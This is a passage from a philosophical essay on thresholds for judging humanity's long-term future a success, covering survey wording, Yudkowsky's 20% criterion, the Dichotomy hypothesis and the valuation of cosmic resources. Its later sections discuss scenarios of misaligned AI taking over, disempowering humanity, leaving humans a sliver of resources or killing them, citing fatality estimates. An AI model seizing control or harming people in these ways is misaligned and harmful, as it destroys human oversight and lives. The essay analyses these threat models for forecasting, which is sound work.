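A second survey from about the same time suggests that wording can matter. It asked 75 people for the probability of an "existential catastrophe" due to AI, and included misuse of AI as well as accidents. That should have made the answers higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower, with a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. One of the people who ran it thought some respondents might have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition provided, and that Bensinger's phrase, "drastically less than it could have been", sounds more likely. But MIRI staff, who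 are unusually pessimistic, made up about 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation in Bensinger's survey and about 2% in the other. The second survey was also multiple-choice, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have nudged people toward low answers. The published averages aren't enough to separate these effects.

The reader who had questioned Bensinger suggested two repairs. One was to ask about a loss of more than X% of the future's value, with a specific number for X, and Bensinger agreed that he would probably do this if he ran the survey again. The other was to ask what fraction of the future's value people expected to be lost. This requires no threshold, but it doesn't distinguish a chance of losing everything from a certain but moderate loss. Somebody who foresees a 30% chance of losing everything and somebody who is certain of losing 30% would both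 answer 30%. With a 50% cutoff, the first would report a 30% chance of catastrophe and the second would report no chance.

Another contributor to the discussion proposed an absolute threshold instead of a percentage, while admitting that its exact level was arbitrary. It seemed wrong to this contributor to say that an existential catastrophe had occurred in a future that anyone would find mind-bogglingly good, just because a total utilitarian could imagine a better one. The proposal values one year in the lives of the billion happiest people of 2020 at a billion units, so a unit is about one year of a very happy person's life. A future worth more than 10³⁰ units counts as "astronomically good", and an event that leads to it is not an existential catastrophe, even if the future achieves far less than 1% of the optimum.

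That bar is low by cosmic standards. A galaxy with a hundred billion stars and a hundred billion such people around each would clear it in a hundred million years. With the same number of people around each of the 10²² accessible stars, a civilization would clear it in about nine hours and produce 10⁴³ units over ten billion years, ten trillion times the bar. But a fixed bar has the advantage of not changing when physicists revise their estimates of what a civilization could reach, whereas the same future's share of possible value would change.

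## Whether any percentage is arbitrary

An obvious objection to Yudkowsky's 20% is that he could just as well have picked 15% or 30%. The objection rests on three premises. First, the value of a future varies continuously, or almost continuously, since for almost any future we can imagine another that is very slightly better. Second, nothing else changes at 20%; no kind of happiness or freedom becomes possible that was impossible at 19%. Third, we should call one future a success and another a failure only if some difference between them is large enough to justify it. If all three premises are true, the difference between 19% and 21% is too small to justify calling one a failure and the other a success, and the same problem arises for any other percentage.

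A threshold can separate two nearly identical futures. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies a civilization uses well, a 20% threshold is 4 billion of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A civilization that uses exactly 4 billion as well as possible has an okay outcome, and one that uses 3,999,999,999 does not. Even Bensinger, who is strict about losses, said that losing one galaxy is not an existential catastrophe. The threshold also puts futures at 21% and 95% of possible value in the same category.

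When a reader on the forum LessWrong asked Yudkowsky why 20% was okay but a tiny fraction of that was not, he answered that the number was "arbitrary and personal". He said that, given how bad things look now, he would grab an outcome above about 20% but keep looking if it were much lower.

His explanation makes the number a little less arbitrary than he admits. The lowest price a homeowner would accept depends partly on what other buyers are likely to offer, and the threshold similarly depends on what future we could otherwise expect. Someone who could count on an 80% future by holding out would be foolish to settle for 20%, whereas even 10% would please someone who otherwise expected 2%. But then the number reflects Yudkowsky's view of humanity's prospects, and someone more hopeful should apply a higher threshold to the same outcomes.

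### Vague boundaries

The reply is also less exact than the definition. The question on Manifold requires at least 20%, whereas Yudkowsky says he would reject a future "much under" 20%, which leaves 19% undecided. Perhaps the boundary between okay and not okay is vague but still marks a real difference. Nobody can name the second at which day turns into night, but noon and midnight still differ. In the same way, 2% and 80% of possible value can be very different even if no single step between them matters. Anyone who argues that they must be alike because each small step leaves the verdict unchanged is repeating the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand at a time never seems to destroy the heap.

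This is a good defence of words like "drastic", but a weaker defence of a number. Greaves relied on something similar when she welcomed some vagueness in her definition of existential catastrophe. A defender has to replace "at least 20%" with something like "roughly a fifth or more", which leaves some futures neither clear successes nor clear failures. Suppose five futures are equally likely, with shares of 0, 5, 15, 25 and 90%. If everything from 10% to 30% is borderline, there is a 20% chance of clear success, a 40% chance of clear failure and a 40% chance of a borderline outcome. That may be the honest answer, but nobody could settle a bet on success if the outcome were borderline.

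It is also unclear what the vague category "okay" adds to the scale. Day and night differ in whether the sun is up, but the only difference mentioned so far between a 2% future and an 80% future is 78 percentage points of value, which the scale already records. If "okay" is supposed to mean more than "high on the scale", something else has to change as value increases, at least gradually. Yudkowsky's other condition, that existing humans don't suffer death or another awful fate, identifies such a difference, but it is separate from the 20% threshold and doesn't support it.

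### Cutoffs by convention

Governments draw poverty lines so that they can count the poor in the same way every year. They do not believe that people just above the line live much better than people just below it, and many different lines would work as long as the chosen one stayed fixed. A threshold for good futures could be a similar convention.

For reporting, this is a reasonable defence, provided that forecasters state which threshold they are using. With the five futures above, thresholds of 1%, 10%, 20% and 50% give an 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% chance of success. None of these figures is wrong, because each answers a different question. A forecaster can also avoid picking one threshold by giving the chance of success at all of them. If no future is worse than the zero point, the expected value follows directly. The chance of success is 80% for thresholds up to 5%, then 60% up to 15%, 40%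 up to 25% and 20% up to 90%. Multiplying each chance by the width of its range and adding the results gives

0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 65 = 27

so the expected share is 27%, the same as the plain average of the five futures. Moving the threshold changes the chance of success by up to 60 points and leaves this figure where it was.

Conventional cutoffs do more harm when people use them to choose between actions. A minister who wants to reduce the number of people below the poverty line can do so most cheaply by giving small sums to those just under it and nothing to the poorest. Similarly, a policy that raises the 15% future to 20% increases the chance of an okay outcome from 40% to 60%, but adds only 1 point of expected value. Raising the 25% future to 90% adds 13 points but doesn't change that chance. A policy that raises the 15% future to 20% and lowers the 90% future to 20%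 also increases the chance of an okay outcome from 40% to 60%, even though expected value falls from 27% to 14%.

Few people want to apply a threshold rigidly. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse describes aiming for "great" futures as a heuristic, like Maxipok, for approximating the choice with the highest expected value. He thinks it fairly plausible that maximizing the chance of passing some "great" threshold would sometimes lead to a worse plan, such as centralizing power on a massive scale and hoping that whoever holds it makes the right decisions. Whether the heuristic is good depends on how the likely futures are distributed.

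### A gap between good and bad futures

Possible futures may well form a continuum, as in the objection's first premise, but the likely ones could still fall into two separate groups. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a future with almost none of the possible value and a 60% chance of one with about 95% of it. Every threshold in between then gives a 60% chance of success, so someone who sets the threshold at 10% and someone who sets it at 50% will agree about which likely outcomes are good.

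Bostrom wrote that his concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely futures divide "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", one very good and the other very bad. It is less useful if many futures are about equally plausible and range continuously from bad to good. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi call this idea Dichotomy. They define it as the claim that, whatever people do, the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is very strongly bimodal, meaning that its probability distribution has two separate peaks. If some available policy could produce a future halfway between the peaks, Dichotomy would be false, even if that future were very unlikely by default.

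To show why Dichotomy matters for choices, MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action x into two parts, compared with a baseline b in which people waste the time or money they control:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, counting catastrophe as zero. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if humanity survives.

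In the two-cluster example, P_b is 60% and K_b is 95%. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 38 points (40% × 95), while perfecting every surviving future would add only 3 (60% × 5). For the five futures, if only the one at 0% counts as a catastrophe, P_b is 80% and K_b is 33.75%. Eliminating the risk would then add 6.75 points, and perfecting the surviving futures would add 53. Counting successes is therefore a good guide to expected value when there is a wide gap between clusters of futures, but it can otherwise leave out most of what people could gain.

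A gap between clusters of likely futures helps justify Yudkowsky's number only if the number falls inside the gap. If likely futures clustered near zero and near 15% of possible value, any threshold from 1% to 14% would separate the two clusters, but a 20% threshold would count even the good cluster as a failure.

### Do surviving civilizations converge?

One reason to expect a gap is that civilizations above a certain standard might keep improving until they are nearly ideal. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would approach the optimal path over time. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any civilization good enough to achieve, say, 1% of possible value would go on to achieve 90%. They compare it to a planet's gravity, which captures objects that come close enough and lets others escape, leaving none in between. This could happen because a society that reasons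 well would notice its mistakes and take care to hand power to institutions at least as good as its own.

Their main counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls everything. Competition and cultural evolution would not constrain him, so what happens would depend on his preferences. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If learning it would change what he wanted, he could avoid learning it to protect his present goals. A society without a dictator could also make moral mistakes, act out of self-interest, or find that earlier decisions prevent it from doing what it now thinks right.

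A more technical argument for convergence is that people spend a larger share of their money on moral goods as they get richer. Suppose a person's utility is f(x) + g(y), where x is spending on themselves and y is spending on moral goods. Extra spending on themselves brings less and less utility, while moral spending brings the same amount each time. For example, let the utility be 1,000 × ln(x) + 0.001 × y. An extra unit spent on themselves adds 1,000/x, which is more than the 0.001 from moral spending until x reaches a million. Someone with a million therefore gives nothing away, while someone with a trillion keeps a millionth of it and spends the rest on moral goods. If nearly everyone has at least a weak moral preference, the vast wealth of a spacefaring civilization should go mostly to moral ends.

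However, some selfish desires, such as collecting galaxies, have no natural limit, and others have a limit for each individual but none for the group. A person who wants to be richer than everyone else can stop once he is the richest, but if many people want this, they can compete forever. People can also spend their resources on a mistaken morality. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a civilization that spends its surplus on endless temples to its favourite god.

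One reader of the paper suggested that people could converge without being right. If people who want to do whatever turns out to be good share their evidence, they should come to similar views about what is probably good, and so build similar futures. This wouldn't work for people with fixed causes, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can agree on all the facts and still want different things. The shared view could still be mistaken, and futures would then cluster at whatever share of possible value the mistake allowed, which might be 90% or 3%.

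Partial success is a further difficulty. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1, so a serious failure in any one factor leaves little total value.

Such a model need not produce a gap. With three independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of reaching 1% of possible value is about 84%. The chance falls to 40% for a threshold of 10%, 22% for 20% and 3% for 50%. With many more factors, almost all outcomes end up near zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* notes that hundreds of factors could leave the average future with around 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. If each factor averages a half, 66 factors are enough to produce that result. The commentary also objects that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never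 give a negative result, though futures worse than nothing are easy to imagine. Including those futures would extend the distribution below zero without creating a second peak at the top.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

A gap could appear even without convergence if the best uses of resources really were more than a thousand times better than almost all other likely ones. MacAskill and Assadi use the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most moral value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that filled its galaxies with valorium would be near 100%, and almost any other would be below 0.1%. (They also discuss a low ceiling on total value as a third possible source of a gap.)

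Likely uses of matter are the right comparison because people don't arrange matter at random. Some future people will presumably try to do as much good as they can, which makes the very best uses more likely than they would be by chance. A much smaller number may try to do as much harm as they can.

The evidence that some experiences are that much better than others includes personal reports. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky said of the bliss he felt in connection with his epilepsy that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of it. Taken literally, that makes those seconds tens of millions of times as good as ordinary ones, though it is hard to know how literally to take him. In a survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half said that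 the most intense was at least twice as intense as the second. This suggests a wide range, but it would take ten such doublings in a row to reach a factor of a thousand.

Research on perception suggests a narrower range. The perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount to the sensation. Some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern. But the pattern might hold only within each kind of experience. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and holding one baby may still be enormously better than eating ice cream.

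Human experience may also be a poor guide to what is possible. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes by being killed, but nothing can improve them as much that quickly. Natural selection therefore favored making extreme pain easier to produce than extreme joy. Differently designed minds might have joys as intense as the worst human agony. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open, and they think it is even harder if what matters is something other than pleasure. Suppose we create a being that wants a wonderful life far more strongly than any human wants anything. It might get far more satisfaction from that life than we would, or far less from an ordinary life than we do.

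### When several groups share the galaxies

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, the outcome can fall anywhere between the two peaks if some groups produce valorium and others don't. The share of possible value achieved is then roughly the share of the galaxies that the valorium producers hold. Individuals can also split their own resources between selfish projects and moral ones.

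A division like this could last. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. Targets are hard to hit across light-years, and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy the resources the attacker wants. The first allocation of space might then be permanent, and people today could influence it. If those with better values held slightly more power when settlement began, the future would be permanently, if slightly, better. This would raise the future's expected value without preventing anything drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

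One reader replied that division could support Dichotomy if there were enough groups, because their differences would average out. This is right under certain assumptions. Suppose there are a thousand equal territories, and each has an independent 10% chance of using its resources perfectly and otherwise produces nothing. About 97% of the time, the total will be between 8% and 12% of possible value, so nearly every future without extinction would fall in one narrow cluster.

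However, that cluster falls below Yudkowsky's threshold. Survival would almost guarantee success with a 5% threshold and failure with a 20% threshold. If there were only four such territories, the chance of success with a 20% threshold would be about 34%, since one good territory would be enough.

The territories are also unlikely to be independent, because they would all descend from one civilization and might inherit the same AI systems, laws or moral blind spots. These shared influences would spread the totals out again. They would also give people a way to change the average, for instance by doing something before settlement that raised each territory's chance from 10% to 15%. The reader thought the average would be hard to influence, but that is more plausible after the division than before it.

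### Uncertainty about the gap itself

Nobody knows whether civilizations converge, how good the best uses of resources are, or how many groups will divide space. MacAskill and Assadi argue that this uncertainty counts against Dichotomy, because when a distribution with a gap is averaged with one without a gap, the second fills in the gap. The table shows the result for someone equally confident in the two examples used so far.

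| Threshold | Chance of success with two clusters (0% and 95%) | Chance of success with five futures | Chance of success with equal confidence in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Expected value (no threshold) | 57% | 27% | 42% |

The choice of threshold matters again, though only half as much as with the five futures alone.

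Uncertainty alone does not produce middling futures. Moorhouse makes a similar point about forecasts in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, where he says that not knowing who will win an election doesn't imply that all the candidates will share power. If every credible theory put the likely futures near 0% and near 95%, and the theories disagreed only about the probabilities, averaging them would still leave a gap between the two clusters. The argument works only if some theory puts futures such as divided galaxies in the middle, or if the theories at least put the upper cluster in different places.

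MacAskill and Assadi consider a more serious complication. If the best futures would be far more valuable on theories that imply Dichotomy than on other theories, the first group could dominate the calculation even if it was less likely to be true. Convergence might seem to be an example, because someone could think that civilizations will converge on the best society only if there are objective moral truths to discover, and that much less is at stake if there are none.

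They reply that objective moral truths wouldn't ensure convergence, since future rulers could bind themselves in advance to their original plans or make sure they never hear the arguments that would change their minds. A reader objected to the other half of the reasoning, that the stakes are lower if there are no such truths. This isn't obvious, because many philosophers who reject objective moral truth still hold that people should help the poor, even in a world where nobody cared about the poor. The result for the valorium hypothesis depends on how one compares units of value between theories. Methods that give the hypothesis extra weight give even more weight to its more extreme versions, which leads back to an infinite expected value.

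### How much probability lies in the middle

Some readers thought that MacAskill and Assadi had chosen too strong a target. One pointed out that Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb, and that a rule of thumb should be judged against other rules people could follow. This reader thought the paper showed that there may be better actions than reducing existential risk, but gave little help in finding them. Another thought Maxipok was easier to agree on, because the United States, China and Russia might all promise not to do things that would end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. A reader of Forethought's summary objected to Maxipok instead, saying that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. It could require slowing AI development, or pressing on so that careful developers solve alignment before reckless ones build something dangerous.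 This difficulty is real, but it also applies to improving the futures in which we survive.

The reader who defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb also proposed a weaker version of Dichotomy, which says that most possible lock-ins that would predictably harm the long-term future would leave it less than 10% as good as it would be without lock-in. The word "most" allows for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a good civilization and a worthless one. If the future without lock-in would achieve 60% of possible value, most of these lock-ins would leave less than 6%, and a 20% threshold would separate the two outcomes. If the future without lock-in would achieve only 15%, both outcomes would fall below the threshold.

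A partial gap like this still limits how much the exact number matters, because moving the threshold from one percentage to another changes the chance of success only by the probability of the futures in between. If there is a 10% chance that the future achieves between 6% and 60% of possible value, two people who set their thresholds anywhere in that range can differ by at most 10 percentage points on the chance of success. If there is a 50% chance, they can differ by up to 50. A third reader expects near-zero value from resources that people use without a thorough process of moral reflection, and near-optimal value from resources that such a process guides. Within each part of the universe, this divide is as sharp as Dichotomy could require. But the whole future could still achieve an intermediate share of possible value, because that share would depend on how much of the universe the process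 controlled, which could be 5%, 20% or 90%.

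## When a tiny share is still an enormous future

Yudkowsky's "arbitrary and personal" reply was to a LessWrong reader who had asked why 20% of possible value is okay but 0.00002% is not. The reader's point was that the smaller future would still feel great to the people living in it. Those two futures differ by a factor of a million, so this is a different objection from one about drawing a line between nearly identical cases such as 19% and 20%.

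Take Forethought's round figure of 10²² accessible star systems, and suppose for now that value is proportional to the number of systems a civilization uses well. Then 0.00002% of possible value corresponds to

2 × 10⁻⁷ × 10²² = 2 × 10¹⁵ star systems

The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars, so this is about 20,000 times as many. If the eight billion people alive today divided them equally, each would get 250,000 star systems. Counted in galaxies, the same share is 4,000 of the 20 billion within reach, which is lower because the star and galaxy counts are separate, rough estimates. Under a 20% threshold, a happy civilization of that size would count as a failure.

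The same share can also look trivial. At Ord's rate of one part in 5 billion a year, humanity would lose 0.00002% of the affectable universe by staying at home for a thousand years, and few people would call that a disaster.

### A life a million times better

One commenter replied to the reader that 0.00002% and 20% both feel like infinity from today, so we react to them in the same way. But the commenter argued that people living in the smaller future would know that they could never have more and that a million times more had once been possible. The commenter asked how the reader would feel if their own life could have been a million times better, but someone had decided for them that both versions were good enough.

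Most people would be angry, though partly because somebody else made the decision. The comparison is also misleading about who loses. If the smaller future has a millionth as many people, all living as well as anyone in the larger one, the missing value would have belonged to people who never exist, and nobody's life is a million times worse than it could have been.

The comparison works better if individuals can use enormous resources themselves. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay about humanity surviving alongside more powerful AI, gives two reasons to think they can. A given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so people with a small allotment could never grow into minds as capable as the strongest superintelligences. Matter and energy will also run short long after the stars have burned out, which limits how long people and civilizations can last.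 How much these constraints limit each person depends on how many people share the allotment. With 250,000 star systems each, they would have a lot of room to grow.

Another reply compared humanity to someone who plays Russian roulette while holding a lottery ticket, for whom surviving without winning the lottery is an okay outcome. This measures success from the player's starting point, whereas Yudkowsky measures it from the jackpot. Missing the jackpot matters less if winning was unlikely, much as Yudkowsky's 20% depends on what else humanity could expect. He thinks the odds are terrible, so by this reasoning he should be satisfied with less than most people would be.

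One participant thought it disingenuous to argue that AI is extremely likely to lead to a bad outcome for humans if "bad" includes hundreds of galaxies of thriving humans. The charge has limited force against Yudkowsky, because he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, which is roughly what people will imagine when they hear "bad outcome". It would be a fair criticism of a forecaster who gave extinction a 5% chance and a comfortable life in a few hundred galaxies a 90% chance, and then announced a 95% chance of a bad outcome.

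### How big is each step?

One commenter felt that going from extinction to a millionth of the endowment was a bigger step than going from a millionth to a fifth. If value is proportional to resources, the first step adds 0.0001 percentage points and the second adds almost 20, about 200,000 times as much. But the first step did not feel infinitely bigger to the commenter, which rules out treating utility as the logarithm of wealth, as economists often do, because the logarithm goes to minus infinity as wealth goes to zero.

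A small change to the logarithm reproduces the feeling. Let the value of *n* well-used star systems be log₁₀(1 + *n*):

| Outcome | Star systems | Value | Share of possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.00002% of the endowment | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 15.3 | 70% |
| A millionth | 10¹⁶ | 16 | 73% |
| A fifth | 2 × 10²¹ | 21.3 | 97% |
| Everything | 10²² | 22 | 100% |

Under this formula, going from extinction to a millionth of the available resources adds three times as much value as going from a millionth to a fifth. A civilization would reach 20% of possible value with about 25,000 star systems. Someone who accepted the formula could therefore keep Yudkowsky's threshold and still call the reader's future okay. Much of the disagreement is about how value grows with resources, and changing the 20% threshold would not settle it.

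However, if the figures also serve as utilities for choosing between gambles, anyone who uses the formula should prefer a guaranteed 0.00002% of the endowment to a two-thirds chance of everything and a one-third chance of extinction. Some people would gladly make that choice. But the formula was built to fit a feeling, and if the scale-sensitivity reply is right that all these quantities feel infinite, that feeling is poor evidence of how value grows.

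### Existing people and possible people

One commenter suggested that the answer depends on whose point of view one takes. Someone asking how current humans will feel about the outcome can be happy with 0.00002%. But if one adds up the welfare of everyone who could ever live, and assumes it is roughly proportional to the number of galaxies, 0.00002% is far worse than 20%. The commenter saw no conflict between accepting this total-welfare view and expecting to be personally happy with the smaller share.

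Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls these the person-affecting and impersonal perspectives. The first considers the interests of people who already exist. The second also includes all the future people whose existence depends on what we do.

His paper adopts the person-affecting perspective, and its simplest model shows how little the galaxies matter from there. Without superintelligence, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

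(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The cosmic endowment doesn't appear in this calculation at all. Eight billion people living 1,400 years each comes to about 10¹³ years of life, and a hundred billion people around a single star would live that many in little more than a century.

Bostrom doesn't offer this as his final view of what humanity should do, because he regards the interests of existing people as one part of a more complicated ethics. He also rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A person who puts down the revolver is safe, but without superintelligence about 170,000 people will go on dying every day. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery. This changes the lottery-ticket argument too, because people who survived but won nothing would still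 be dying as they do now. For existing people, a small portion of the universe is a good outcome only if good medicine comes with it. If life expectancy after superintelligence were 60 years instead of 1,400, the highest acceptable risk in his model would fall from 97% to 33%.

The impersonal perspective gives very different results. With a hundred billion people around each star, 0.00002% of the endowment supports 2 × 10²⁶ people at a time and 20% supports 2 × 10³². Even the smaller number is about 25 million billion times today's population. By an impartial sum, an AI that killed everyone alive and then built a flourishing civilization in a fifth of the star systems would therefore be better than one that spared everyone, left them 0.00002% and wasted the rest. Most existing people would presumably prefer the second AI, though neither outcome is okay by Yudkowsky's definition.

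The two perspectives also disagree about waiting. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that humanity could get much more than a sliver of the universe if it delayed superintelligence, perhaps by as little as 1,000 years. It argues that nearly all the other existential risks on that timescale are man-made, so a civilization coordinated enough to keep such a pause could probably handle them too. By waiting, humanity would lose only about 0.00002% of the galaxies, the same share that the reader would have been delighted to receive. But everyone alive today would probably be dead by then, unless cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) worked or medicine improved greatly without superintelligence.

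The perspectives differ less if existing people care about more than their own lifespans. Many want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue, and Bostrom acknowledges that counting years of life leaves such wishes out. If enough living people want their descendants to spread through the galaxies, losing the galaxies is a loss to them too. CEV mixes the perspectives because it extrapolates the wishes of existing humans, who might want a great deal for people who don't exist yet.

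### Relative and absolute standards

A percentage threshold is a relative standard, since it compares an outcome with what was possible. An absolute standard is based only on what the outcome contains, such as how many people live and how well.

Imagine the same civilization in two universes. In both, it fills one galaxy with excellent lives and can never have more. In the first universe, five galaxies were ever within reach, so its share is 20%, which meets Yudkowsky's numerical threshold. In the second, 20 billion were within reach, so its share is 0.000000005%. People's lives are the same in both, so an absolute standard gives both the same result.

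A relative standard is useful for judging missed opportunities. A farmer whose field yields ten tons of wheat may feed her family well, but if the field could have yielded a thousand tons, she has farmed it badly. That judgment only makes sense if the larger harvest was possible. Ord points out that fewer than 5% of the galaxies we can now observe will ever be within our reach, so even a perfect future would score below 5% if we measured it against the observable universe. That would not make it a failure, because no choice could have secured the rest.

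Absolute standards have the opposite weakness: they don't distinguish between outcomes above the bar. Under one proposal, a future is astronomically good if it contains more than 10³⁰ years of very happy life. A civilization with 0.00002% of the endowment and a hundred billion very happy people around each star would pass that bar in 5,000 years, and the standard would give no reason to prefer a future a million times larger.

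The bar distinguishes between small shares that a 20% threshold treats alike. A hundred billion people around one star, roughly the population of Forethought's common-sense utopia, would produce 10²¹ happy years in ten billion years and fall short of the bar by a factor of a billion. This civilization and the larger one both fail the 20% test, although the larger one has two million billion times the resources.

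### Why one number is not enough

A forecast is more useful if it reports survival, welfare and the share of possible value separately, because people want to know different things about the future. Suppose two forecasters each give a 10% chance of an okay outcome. Otherwise, the first expects everyone to die, and the second expects people to live comfortably around a few stars. They report the same number, even though only the second expects today's children to reach adulthood.

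Leaving out the middle case can also distort forecasts. If the only options are extinction and a future in which humanity gets a large part of the universe, forecasters can't predict that humans will survive but get very little. Those who doubt that AIs would share the galaxies are pushed toward predicting extinction, and those who think humans will survive are pushed toward predicting the large share.

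*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly distinguishes human extinction, irreversible civilizational collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and warns that avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course, along with any realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people survive and are materially prosperous. It also doesn't require a violent takeover, because people could hand over one decision after another until they were no longer able to take them back.

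That definition concerns control, which is different from both welfare and value. People could be happy without control, or keep control and waste most of what they had. So a complete forecast would also cover who is likely to be in charge.

### Surviving on what the AI leaves

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AI will probably take almost all of the cosmic endowment and leave humans to live well on the rest. Farm animals suffer because people get something out of them, but superintelligent AIs would have no use for humans and so no practical reason to make them miserable. If the AIs cared even slightly about human welfare, perhaps because their training data came from humans, they could keep people alive and well using very few of their resources. Similarly, humans probably wouldn't let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it took few resources and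 carried no risk.

The AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. That would reduce the resources the AI could eventually use by well under a billionth, which is consistent with Ord's figure for a year's delay.

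Whether an AI would give up even this much depends on how its concern for humans works. One critic objected that a billionth of all reachable galaxies is still several whole galaxies, which an AI could use for things it liked better. A shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her budget on apples. The reply was that some kinds of caring don't work like this. An AI might be willing to use a billionth of its resources for humans however rich it became, much as people who would like another galaxy probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get one. Human survival could therefore depend on whether the AI measures what it gives up as a share of its resources or as an absolute amount.

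A reader of the disempowerment essay observed that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily leave Earth its sunlight just because that sunlight was a tiny share of its resources. The share might be comparable to a couple of dollars for a billionaire, and billionaires don't give a couple of dollars to everyone who could use them. The essay's defender answered that rich people do fund a lot of philanthropy, and that humanity as a whole is harder to overlook than any one stranger.

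Redwood Research's own estimates, which it describes as low-effort and very speculative, are less comfortable than the cost figure suggests. If misaligned AI takes over, they put the chance of human extinction at around 25%. Most of that comes from industrial expansion, for example from AIs boiling the oceans, and the rest from killing during the takeover or from AIs that specifically want people dead. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected death toll is therefore

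25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

or about half of the people alive today. A commenter who followed the same reasoning gave only a 10–15% chance that the AI would have even a little reason to keep humans around, which would make extinction far more likely.

Soares replied to these estimates that he was glad both sides agreed on what he considered the main point, that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best leave humans as something like zoo animals. He also expected an AI's weak preference for humans to become distorted, so that something other than the people who exist now would satisfy it better, and the AI might replace us with that. He thought the idea that AIs might store copies of people and sell them to aliens was too exotic, and too similar to dying, to need a caveat when explaining the basic danger.

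Soares is judging by a relative standard, and Redwood Research agrees with him on that standard. In its notes, it also expects a takeover to make the future much less good even if people survive. They disagree about survival, which most people would ask about first. Someone who accepts the 25% estimate but tells the public only that AI takeover would ruin the future leaves out a three-in-four chance that humanity survives.

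The table applies five standards to four possible results of an AI takeover. It assumes that every settled star system supports a hundred billion very happy people for ten billion years, that value is proportional to the number of these systems, and that, except in the last column, the AI produces nothing of value elsewhere.

| Standard | Humans keep one star system, nobody dies | Humans keep one star system, half of today's people die | Humans keep 0.00002% of the endowment, nobody dies | Everyone dies, the AI's own civilization achieves 50% of possible value |
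|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| People alive today survive and live well | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| At least 10³⁰ years of very happy life | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| At least 20% of possible value | No | No | No | Yes |
| "Okay" by Yudkowsky's definition | No | No | No | No |

The first three results are also existential catastrophes by Greaves's definition. If the expected share before the takeover was 8%, a fall to 0.00002% destroys more than 99.999% of the expected value of humanity's future, so it qualifies whether the definition requires a loss of 50% or 90%.

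These verdicts would change if the AI did something worthwhile with the other stars. In the Manifold answer where an AI with strange motives fills the universe with cheerful life, humans might hold a single star system even though the outcome achieved well over 20% of possible value. That outcome would be okay by Yudkowsky's definition, but Sienicki and Sienicki would still count it as permanent disempowerment if people had no say in what happened beyond their own star and no way to gain a say.

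## Maximizing expected value instead of passing a line

The standards in the last table all sort futures into passes and failures. Someone who maximizes expected value doesn't need to sort them, because she weighs every gain or loss by its size and probability.

In her view, using a threshold discards most of this information. With a 20% threshold, raising a guaranteed future from 1% to 19% of possible value achieves nothing, although it makes the future nineteen times as good. Someone who only wants to pass the threshold should even give up a guaranteed 19% future for a one-in-a-million chance of a 20% future and otherwise extinction, because the 19% future cannot count as a success. A maximizer would take that gamble only with at least a 95% chance of the 20% future. Someone guaranteed a 20% future would make the opposite mistake, turning down a 99% chance of the best achievable future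 because it comes with a 1% risk of failure.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

People who follow Maxipok also ignore some gains and losses. A formula in MacAskill and Assadi's paper for Forethought shows how much value they can lose by doing so. It splits the effect of an action x, compared with a baseline b, into two parts. They call the first part, (Pₓ − P_b)K_b, the action's existential impact, which comes from changing P, the chance of avoiding catastrophe. They call the second part, Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b), its trajectory impact, which comes from changing K, the expected value of the futures that avoid catastrophe.

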